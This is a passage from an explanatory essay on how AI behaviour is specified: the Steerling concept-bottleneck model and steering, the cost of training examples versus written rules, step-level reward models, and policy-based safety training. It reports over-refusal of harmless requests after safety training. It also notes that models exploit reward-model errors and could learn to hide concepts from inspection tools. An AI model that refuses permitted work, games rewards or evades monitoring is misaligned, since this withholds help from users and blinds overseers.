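1. Atlas cuts 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. A language model with 24 billion parameters writes 10 to 15 short tags for each, such as "machine learning" or "fishing techniques". This produced about 14 million different tags.
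2. A program groups tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discards about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model names the rest, and the program merges near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts, to which Guide Labs added roughly 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to alignment.
3. A much smaller network learns to assign these labels from 2.3 million of the chunks. Guide Labs then used it to label 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

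The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model judged how relevant each one was to its chunk, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means barely present. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50, but the small network's labels averaged only 2.94 on new text. Steerling learned from labels from this network. Human annotators checked only 50 chunks at each of the first two steps, and Guide Labs reports no human ratings for the network's labels.

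Nine annotators also read lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then compared possible names without knowing who or what had written them. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. These results are good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words, but they do not show whether Steerling's concept activates for the right reasons.

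The labels record only the concepts that the small network detected. The concept loss treats all others as absent, so training discourages Steerling from detecting concepts that the small network missed.

Atlas removes the need for people to label text by hand, but it requires computing and loses some accuracy. With Atlas, human knowledge enters Steerling in two ways. The architecture provides a slot for each concept and a fixed path from the slot to the output, but the content of each slot still comes from a vast quantity of labelled training data.

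### The price in performance

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same list of concepts, its share would be about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters and under 1% in the largest models, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the module.

To test whether the module also makes a model learn less well, Ismail and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without it, in three sizes, using both diffusion models and models that generate one token at a time. The two models in each pair stayed close in accuracy throughout training, and the module appeared to add a small, constant penalty.

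The larger study in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also concludes that the penalty is a small, fixed offset in scaling, but its fitted formulas support this less clearly. For diffusion models, loss scaled with compute to the power of −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it, so the gap between the two curves is not fixed. Guide Labs attributes the steeper curve to the smallest models, which the long list of concepts burdened most. The penalty did not grow over the range tested, but Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. Its actual loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.25 predicted by a simple power law and the 2.61 predicted by a formula with a minimum achievable loss.

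Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling with six models from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, roughly 10% below the other models' average of 57.8%. It beat the two weakest, LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the strongest, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 points. All six date from early 2025 or before. They also differ from Steerling in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance. It does show that a model with this bottleneck can be useful at a far larger scale than earlier concept bottleneck models.

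### How much of a prediction uses the named concepts

When it released the model, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reported that over 84% of each token's score came from the concept module. The later figure, after the last stage of training, is 87.6%. The calculation ignores plus and minus signs:

share = (|known part| + |discovered part|) / (|known part| + |discovered part| + |residual part|)

Both figures combine the named concepts with the discovered ones, and Guide Labs gives no separate share for the named concepts. If the known part contributed 1, the discovered part 6 and the residual 1, the share would be 87.5%, although the named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total. Ignoring the signs can also understate the residual's importance. If the known part adds 3 to a score, the discovered part subtracts 3 and the residual adds 1, the two parts cancel and the residual alone determines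 the total, but the concepts' share under the formula is still 86%.

Guide Labs also deleted the residual from the trained model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the model relies on the concept module, because it measures the effect on the model's answers. Deleting the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model can predict using only the named ones.

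Some of the discovered concepts are easy to understand. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens each one promotes most. One covers British spellings, another unites words for "you" in six languages, and a third responds to broken Unicode characters. On a measure of coherence, most discovered concepts scored between about 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known ones. People assign these names after training, so for this part of the model they are interpreting what the network happened to learn, as they would with an ordinary one.

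### Steering with concepts

Because each concept has its own direction, a user can strengthen a concept without changing the prompt or retraining the model. The software adds that direction to the hidden states at the positions the model hasn't filled in yet.

Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tried this with 100 concepts and 20 prompts per concept. A language model judged how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

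The obvious alternative is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Guide Labs later compared the two approaches on 72 concepts, scoring both qualities from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
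| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before the further training, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it lowered quality so much that prompting had the better combined score. About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them. The model's training had not included artificially added directions, and the model had not learned to respond to them.

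Guide Labs fixed this with more labelled data. It prepared about 400 million tokens with a concept label on each relevant token, and trained the model on them four times while adding the directions. In a smaller experiment, the combined score was 1.088 after further training without this data and 1.189 with it. So a built-in control also had to be taught through examples before it worked well. Even then, steering only matched the score that plain prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

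A concept's direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it to suppress the concept raises the scores of the tokens it had lowered. Subtracting the concept for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words such as "Publisher" but raised those of unrelated words such as "breakpoints". Guide Labs therefore subtracts only the direction's positive contributions to token scores.

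### Can steering replace safety training?

When Guide Labs released Steerling, it said that steering could replace thousands of safety training examples. Its evidence is in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which used prompts on topics such as weapons, self-harm and manipulation from WildGuard, a dataset that includes harmful requests. In one intervention, the company suppressed the concepts that were active when the model gave a harmful answer. In the other, it recorded the pattern of concepts behind the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model's response to a harmful prompt.

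Together, these interventions cut the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect.

Steering achieved this substantial reduction without new safety examples, but the result does not establish that steering can replace them. The fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model with eight billion parameters, not Steerling, so differences between the models could have affected the comparison. A fair test would fine-tune Steerling on the same 10,000 examples. Guide Labs also did not compare steering with a prompt instructing the model to refuse harmful requests. Prompting takes fewer resources than either method and did well in the general steering test.

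A more serious gap is that Guide Labs reports no results for harmless prompts. A model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every prompt, but a useful model has to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Corrective examples can teach this distinction by pairing dangerous requests with similar innocent ones. Suppressing a concept does not make this distinction, so a model with its explosives concept turned down may give worse answers to a quarry manager asking how to store explosives safely.

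How many examples steering saves also depends on whether one counts the existing labels. Steering needed no new safety labels because Atlas had already labelled the training data. Once that labelling is done, each additional intervention takes little work, which helps developers who expect to make many corrections, provided the concepts they need are on the list. Even after steering, more than a quarter of the harmful prompts still succeeded, and Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

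### Do the labels drive the decisions?

A LessWrong user raised a more basic objection in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*: training a model's internal activity to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The user called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the readings of the tool used to inspect it. If training rewards a reading, the model may learn to produce that reading without the behaviour it is supposed to indicate.

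Guide Labs replies that Steerling's concepts are part of the calculation. The concept activations feed directly into the token scores, so anyone can calculate in advance how much changing one activation will change each score, then make the change and check. In an ordinary model, a researcher might train a separate probe to detect a concept in the hidden state, but the model's output might not depend on what the probe detects.

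This answers the objection as the post states it, but leaves open whether the names are right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* itself separates these questions, using the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution would be exactly correct, but its name would mislead readers. This is called leakage, and training a language model strongly encourages it, because almost any extra information can help predict the next words.

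Guide Labs' measurements are partly reassuring. Given one text that contains a known concept and one that does not, Steerling ranks them correctly about 96% of the time. The judge scored the match between concept names and promoted tokens at 3.77 out of 5 on average. These results show that the concepts respond to roughly the right texts and promote roughly the right words, but the activations could still carry other information. Rounding the activations, as in the gull example, would test this more directly.

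The explanations also begin late in the computation. Thirty-two transformer layers determine which concepts activate, and the exact split covers only the step from those concepts to the token scores. Most of the named concepts are topics. A user who learns that "Risk and Danger" contributed to a piece of financial advice knows what the answer was about, but not why the model advised against buying the stock. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. Someone who wants a network to reason with a human model, such as a theory of investment risk, would also need to constrain the earlier layers.

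### Guiding training with interpretability tools

Goodfire, another interpretability company, proposes an alternative that does not require a fixed list of concepts. Developers use interpretability tools to see what a network is learning, then adjust its training. For example, if they find that a gull classifier relies on beaches in the background, they could add photographs of the same species inland or add a penalty for using the background.

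This approach works with ordinary architectures, and people need to intervene only where they find a problem. It could also make teaching through data more efficient, because developers would know which examples were missing instead of waiting for the network to fail.

Interpreting a trained network depends on tools that may be wrong. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's activity into many simpler features that people then try to name. Guide Labs cites research in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features in the same network. A developer who acts on one set of features might therefore be correcting an artefact of the tool.

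The objection to training on an inspection tool's readings is stronger when the tool is separate from the network, because such a tool only observes the network, whereas Steerling's concepts feed into its output by design. If the loss rewards a low reading for "beach", the network could learn to represent beaches in a form the tool doesn't detect and continue to use them. Adding inland photographs carries less of this risk because it changes the task, so a network that still relied on beaches would get those photographs wrong.

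## What it costs to specify behaviour by examples

Adding inland photographs of gulls fills one gap in a classifier's training data. According to the argument from cost, filling such gaps one at a time is more expensive than stating the knowledge directly. Simple arithmetic and the prices researchers have paid for data let us test each premise of that argument.

### Counting the situations

Suppose an online shop wants a network to decide refund requests. For each request, the shop records ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the item is faulty, whether the customer has opened it and whether the customer bought it less than 30 days ago. If the facts can occur in any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of request, and 100 examples of each kind come to 102,400 examples. An eleventh fact, such as whether the customer lives abroad, doubles this to 204,800. With twenty facts, the total is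 about 105 million.

A written policy does not grow this way. "Refund anything faulty, and refund other items if they are unopened and less than 30 days old" uses three facts and settles all 1,024 kinds of request. Adding an eleventh fact does not change the policy unless the shop wants refunds to depend on it.

So it is true that nobody can list every situation. But the figure of 102,400 examples assumes that the network learns nothing about one kind of request from examples of another, so the shop may need fewer.

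### The price of checking

The shop also needs to know whether training worked. If the network mishandles a fraction p of requests, the chance that it handles n independent requests correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the shop to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the network must handle about 30,000 randomly chosen requests without a mistake, and someone has to know the right decision for each. If the network makes one mistake, the shop needs about 47,000 requests.

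After each retraining, the count starts again. The new test should use fresh requests, because the old ones are no longer an independent sample once developers have corrected failures on them.

A network trained with a penalty for breaking the refund policy needs the same test as one taught through data. A hard constraint makes that test unnecessary, but someone still has to check that the rule is right and that the program implements it correctly.

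### Rare cases

Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a product that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire risk, and that customers must not send back by post. To find 100 such requests in ordinary traffic, someone would have to check about a million. At 15 cents per check, that costs $150,000, or $1,500 for each useful example.

The general test barely covers these cases, since 30,000 random requests contain only about three recalls. To show that the network mishandles fewer than 1% of recalls, the shop needs 300 of them, and must go through about three million requests to find them. Combinations of facts quickly become rare, since two independent facts that each hold for 1% of requests occur together in one request out of 10,000.

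Someone could write examples of recalls instead of waiting for real ones, but they would first have to think of recalls. If the same people write the training examples and the tests, a case that none of them thought of will be missing from both, so the tests will not reveal the gap.

Rules have the same gaps. The shop's policy is to refund a faulty battery, but it doesn't cover whether the customer should post it. Still, anyone who reads the policy can work out what it implies for a recalled battery, while reading 100,000 examples would not let them predict how a network will handle a recalled battery.

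### Why data is an indirect way to specify behaviour

The cost argument also assumes that an example affects a network's behaviour in other situations only through the network's inductive bias. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. They argue that most current alignment methods work by changing a model's training data. Their examples include fine-tuning on chosen answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

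In each case, developers directly control only the data. The data determine which parameters have a low loss. Training finds some of those parameters, and the internal structure they form determines what the model does in a new situation.

Training might therefore settle on a shortcut that is simpler than the intended behaviour and right almost all the time. To show how, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks. For n examples, the theory predicts a preference for the solution with the lower value of

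n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. A simple but slightly wrong solution wins as long as

n / ln n < (extra complexity of the correct solution) / (extra loss of the simple one)

Suppose the λ of the shop's full policy is 10 higher than that of the shortcut "refund anything less than 30 days old", while the shortcut's average loss is 0.01 higher. Training favours the shortcut until there are about 9,100 examples. If the shortcut's mistakes were 100 times rarer, its extra loss would be 0.0001, and training would favour it until there were about 1.4 million. By this account, rare cases take many examples to teach for a second reason, which is that mistakes on them hardly affect the average loss and so training does little to correct them.

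The formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, but networks train by gradient descent, so Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept. They cite one experiment in which a transformer moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training. The simpler solution generalised and the complex one memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

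Their conclusion is also milder than the argument from cost. They call current fine-tuning methods surprisingly effective, and they want a science of how patterns in data shape a model, so that developers can choose data more deliberately. A 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, goes further, saying that alignment is simply choosing the right data. One reason it gives is that different architectures often learn very similar representations from the same data. The orbit experiments are a counterexample to this, because Liu and colleagues got a network to represent forces instead of ellipses by shortening its context.

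### Rewriting examples to isolate what matters

People can write training examples that leave less to inductive bias. Counterfactually augmented data, for example, consists of pairs that differ only in what should change the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked online workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews had learned that "horror" signals a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. Workers had no reason to edit such words, so "horror" appeared in both versions of a review, once with each label, and no longer helped predict the label.

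The table shows the accuracy of a small LSTM network on both kinds of review.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 81.5% | 92.0% |

On the rewritten reviews, 1,700 targeted examples raised accuracy far more than 17,000 extra ordinary ones. BERT, a larger network already trained on a lot of text, started out more accurate and gained less. Training it on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, also gave higher accuracy than training it on 3,400 ordinary ones, both on Amazon product reviews (85.1% against 80.0%) and on Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%).

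Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence for a second task. The whole study cost $10,778.14, or about 94 cents for each of the roughly 11,500 revised examples in the final datasets. This total excludes the researchers' time, including the four weeks they spent inspecting every rewritten review. At 65 cents each, the shop's 102,400 examples would cost about $67,000, and the 105 million for twenty facts would cost about $68 million.

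Later studies found that the gains often did not carry over to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used the second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks on 8,300 examples from Kaushik and colleagues' augmented data, most of them rewritten, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The augmented data gave no advantage on sentences from other sources, and the networks trained on it were worse at ignoring an irrelevant "and false is not true" at the end of a sentence. Minimal edits reuse most of the original wording, and the augmented data contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits if an edit takes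 as long as writing a new example.

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* why such data can do harm. For example, the sentence "The two children are eating" follows from a description of two children with a pizza. A worker can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and a network can learn to ignore numbers just as it learned to ignore "horror".

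Their experiments showed this effect. With 1,400 training examples in every case, networks trained on edits that inserted words reached 79% accuracy on new examples of that kind, compared with 75% for networks trained on ordinary data. But on edits that added or removed a negation, they reached only 55%, while the networks trained on ordinary data reached 69%. Using more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on sentences from other sources. The workers therefore have to vary every feature that matters, and someone has to know what those features are, which is also much of what makes writing the rule difficult.

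### Labels on each step of reasoning

Examples can also teach how to reach an answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of reward model, a network that scores other models' answers. One learned from whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, which a program can check. The other learned from people's labels marking each step of a solution as right, wrong or neutral. These step labels make up the PRM800K dataset, which has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. Even at 15 cents each, the labels would cost $120,000, and people who can check competition mathematics usually earn more than that rate implies.

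To test the reward models, the researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. On recent mathematics and science exams, the reward model trained on step labels chose a right answer 72.9% of the time. The one trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, although it had about ten times as much training data. The most common answer was right 61.3% of the time.

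Because human labels were expensive, Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model in place of human labellers for a more controlled comparison, and step labels again did better. They also found that focusing the labelling on wrong solutions that an existing reward model rated highly was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

Other developers soon tried to avoid human labels. A popular method takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts the step as right if any attempt reaches the known answer. These labels can be wrong, because a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels. The last column combines a reward model's accuracy at finding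 the first wrong step with its accuracy at recognising solutions with no wrong steps.

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers chosen from eight | Score for locating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts to finish the solution | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgement of another language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, even with less than a third of the data. They were no better for choosing among eight answers, and taking the most common answer beat all three reward models, at 66.2%. A developer who measured only final answers would conclude that the cheap labels were just as good. The human-labelled solutions came from a different model and set of problems, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

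DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave up on reward models that score each reasoning step while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that automatic labels may be poor and that manual labelling does not scale. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeek relied instead on automatic checks of the final answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how the model tried different approaches to mathematics and programming problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends such rule-based checks wherever possible because they resist manipulation.

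This change partly supports the argument from cost. Developers replaced a large collection of human judgements with a short written rule, such as "the program must pass these tests", and let the model generate its own attempts. But the rule covers only the result, and Lightman and colleagues note that models trained on outcomes regularly reach right answers by wrong reasoning. DeepSeek also did not find a reliable rule for open-ended writing, so it continued to use example answers there.

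A rule can also check individual steps if each has a definite form. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes checks based on each step's declared input and output types, which need no step labels. For ordinary reasoning in words, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes the central challenge as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work.

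### The human labour behind training text

Developers collected most of the text that language models learn from on the internet, at little or no cost. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write it. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

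Writing the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. These estimates are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

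These figures show how much human work the models depend on, but they are a poor measure of what it costs to specify behaviour, because most of that text teaches a model language and general knowledge, and people wrote it for other purposes. A developer who wants a particular behaviour pays for the extra examples, and their price depends heavily on who writes them. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation. At five minutes each, the shop's 102,400 examples would take about 8,500 hours and cost between $8,500 and $427,000.

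### Networks do not need every combination

The most important reply to the argument from cost is that networks generalise. Suppose the shop's network considers only rules that depend on at most three of the ten facts. There are 120 ways to choose three facts and 256 possible rules for each choice, so it has at most 30,720 candidates. A candidate that fails on more than a fraction p of requests will fit n random examples with a probability of at most about e^(−pn). The chance that any such candidate fits them all is therefore at most 30,720 × e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when

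n = ln(30,720 / 0.05) / p ≈ 13.3 / p

About 1,330 examples are enough for a failure rate below 1%. An eleventh fact raises this to about 1,365, whereas it would add 102,400 examples if every combination had to be covered. With only one candidate, the formula gives 3/p, the number needed for checking.

So the number of examples needed depends on how many rules the network treats as possible, and hardly at all on the number of situations. This avoids the exponential growth, provided the network's inductive bias favours the right kind of rule. Real networks do not start with a list of 30,720 candidates, and the orbit network's bias did not lead it to Newton's law even after training on 20 billion tokens.

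The saving also shrinks when the shop needs higher reliability. For a failure rate below one in 10,000, it disappears, because the same formula gives 133,000 examples, more than the original 102,400. Because p is an average over all requests, a network can meet this standard and still mishandle many of the recalls.

### Letting models write and label the examples

Language models can now write many of the examples that people used to write. DeepSeek used its R1 model to generate most of a set of 800,000 training samples for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these samples solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that learned by trial and error with automatic checks solved 47.0%. Training on generated examples is an efficient way to pass on a behaviour that some model already has, but it helps less when no existing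 model meets the standard people want.

Results for model-written counterfactuals depend on their quality:

- *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested classifiers that judge opinions about particular features of a product or service. Counterfactuals from a simple prompt raised accuracy on counterfactual pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%. Counterfactuals that had passed validation raised it to 74.6%.
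- In *Macro* (2026), counterfactuals that a model generated directly lowered accuracy on both datasets tested, by 0.8% and 2.2%. Only those from a model with special training for the task improved it on both.
- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that directly generated counterfactuals generally made classifiers more robust on one dataset and often less robust on another.

People's work therefore shifts from writing examples to checking them, and they may not have to check them all. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023), people labelled 10% of the generated examples and a classifier labelled the rest, and the gains were comparable to those from labelling them all by hand.

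Audits find errors in automatically generated labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that human reviewers corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels on reasoning steps, about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), human auditors agreed with 84% of a language model's step labels. Agreement between the labels and a stronger model's was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the labelling model makes the same mistake every time, its errors are more harmful than random ones, because more data will repeat the mistake.

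### Fewer, better-chosen examples

A well-designed example can replace many random ones. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) demonstrated this on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are.

A square and its neighbours can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, but only the square's state and the number of live neighbours matter, which leaves 18 cases. Bibin and Dereventsov drew a 32-by-32 board containing the most informative patterns. They reflected it in both directions, which made it 64 by 64 and showed the network that a pattern's orientation doesn't matter. They trained some networks on this board alone and others on a new random board in each of up to 10,000 rounds. A run counted as successful if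 the network made no mistakes on 100 large test boards.

The network had just 23 parameters, barely enough for the task. When it had to predict two moves ahead, the designed board raised the success rate from 44% to 81% with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and from 26% to 69% with another, RMSprop. When it had to predict one move ahead, Adam's success rate rose from 89% to 96%, but another algorithm's fell from 92% to 69%, and some successful runs took much longer. No network learned to predict three or more moves ahead with either kind of data.

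This is good evidence that the number of examples is a poor guide to what they teach. But Bibin and Dereventsov could design the board only because they knew the rules, and they used the same knowledge to write down parameters that solve the game with no training at all:

next state = max(0, 1 − max(0, live neighbours − 3) − max(0, 3 − live squares in the 3-by-3 block))

When a live square has two live neighbours, the block contains three live squares, both inner terms are zero, and the square survives. An expert who knows a rule this well does not need to teach it through data. Designed examples are more useful when an expert can tell which cases are informative but cannot write the whole rule.

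### What it costs to write a rule

Nobody seems to have measured the working hours needed to build in constraints and to teach through examples for the same task. Papers on constraints usually report accuracy and computing time. Bibin and Dereventsov remark that constraints can make a model more complicated to build, train and deploy, but they do not quantify this.

Some of the work is making the rules consistent with each other. The 243 rules for labelling road videos form 29,403 pairs that could conflict. Mistakes can also have serious consequences, as with the incomplete constraint on TypeScript programs.

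The rule also has to connect to raw input. The refund policy can settle every request only after someone has turned the customer's message into ten yes-or-no facts. "It makes a funny noise, but my son likes it" may or may not describe a faulty toy. People still have to teach concepts like "faulty" through labelled examples, as with the pedestrians in the traffic photographs.

We can still roughly compare costs for the policy itself. Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours writing, testing and correcting it, at $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. Suppose also that each training example costs 94 cents, as Kaushik and colleagues' revisions did. If a 1% failure rate is acceptable, the formula requires 1,330 examples, which would cost about $1,250, so teaching through data is cheaper. For one failure in 10,000, it requires 133,000 examples, which would cost about $125,000, so the written rule is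 cheaper.

The difference in effort grows when the rule changes. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a programmer can update a hand-written rule by changing one number. In the training set, the label is now wrong for every unopened, working item that a customer returned between 14 and 30 days after purchase. The examples record only whether the purchase was less than 30 days old, so someone has to find the exact dates in the original requests, correct the labels and retrain the network.

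Some of the behaviour the shop wants cannot be set by changing such a number. No engineer can write a formula for whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful, but most people can recognise a tactful reply, and the shop can collect as many examples as it is willing to pay for.

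## Training language models on stated principles as well as examples

The shop's managers could write a page about what they expect from a tactful reply and why, even though nobody has a formula for one. Developers of language models write much longer documents of this kind, called model specifications, which set out how an AI model should behave and why. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. At first, developers used written standards mainly to judge or label example answers. They now also train models on the standard itself, by teaching them its text, the reasons behind it, or both.

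### Reasoning over the text of a policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it to train its o-series reasoning models. Its paper, *Deliberative alignment*, explains that a model normally has to infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, which leads to "poor data efficiency" and badly drawn lines between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Written principles do not solve this problem if the model is not trained on them. In Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, written principles help produce the training labels, but the model learns only from the labels.

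Deliberative alignment has four steps:

1. A reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy. It writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
2. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and a program discards the weak ones.
3. The program deletes the policy from the prompts, and the model trains on what remains. To reproduce reasoning that cites the policy, it has to learn what the policy says.
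4. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, with scores from another model that has access to the policy.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, recalls that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more attacks than its older GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy text, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, reasons before answering.

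The method needs no answers written or labelled by people, which also helps when the rules change. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* points out that a policy change can make existing human feedback outdated, just as a shorter return period would make the shop's labels outdated. With deliberative alignment, a developer can edit the policy and have a model regenerate the examples, but must still retrain the network.

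### A thousand examples, and the 41,000 behind them

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to openly available reasoning models with only 1,000 examples. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each, with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning, and 2,368 received full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from the most common topics and sources until 1,000 remained.

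The table shows the average share of safe answers on four tests for two of the five trained models. SafeChain is an older dataset whose written reasoning does not cite policies.

| Training data | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| 1,000 lower-scoring STAR-1 examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
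| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| STAR-1 without the written reasoning | 54.1% | 79.2% |

Across all five models, the share of safe answers rose by an average of 40 percentage points, while scores on mathematics, programming and science fell by about one. Training a model with eight billion parameters took only 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. But the work involved far more than 1,000 examples, because other models had to write and score about 41 for each one that the researchers kept.

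Reasoning about a policy did not help every kind of model. Wang, Tu and colleagues also trained three ordinary models, which answer without reasoning first. All three did better when the training examples contained only answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 97.7% of the time when trained without the written reasoning and 91.4% of the time when trained with it.

An independent test found a larger drawback. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 and also measured how often it refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

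| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence reminder in the prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| STAR-1 plus examples of harmless requests | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| Trained to look up rules when needed | 99.0% | 4.3% |

The reminder, which required no training, did about as well as STAR-1 with the harmless examples added. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that memorising rules encourages a model to refuse by reflex. Their alternative keeps the rules in a separate document with 107 entries and trains the model to decide when to consult it. The scores in the last row may overstate this method's performance, because the network that judged the tests belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the training rewards. Some of the harmless training requests also came from the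 same collection as one of the tests.

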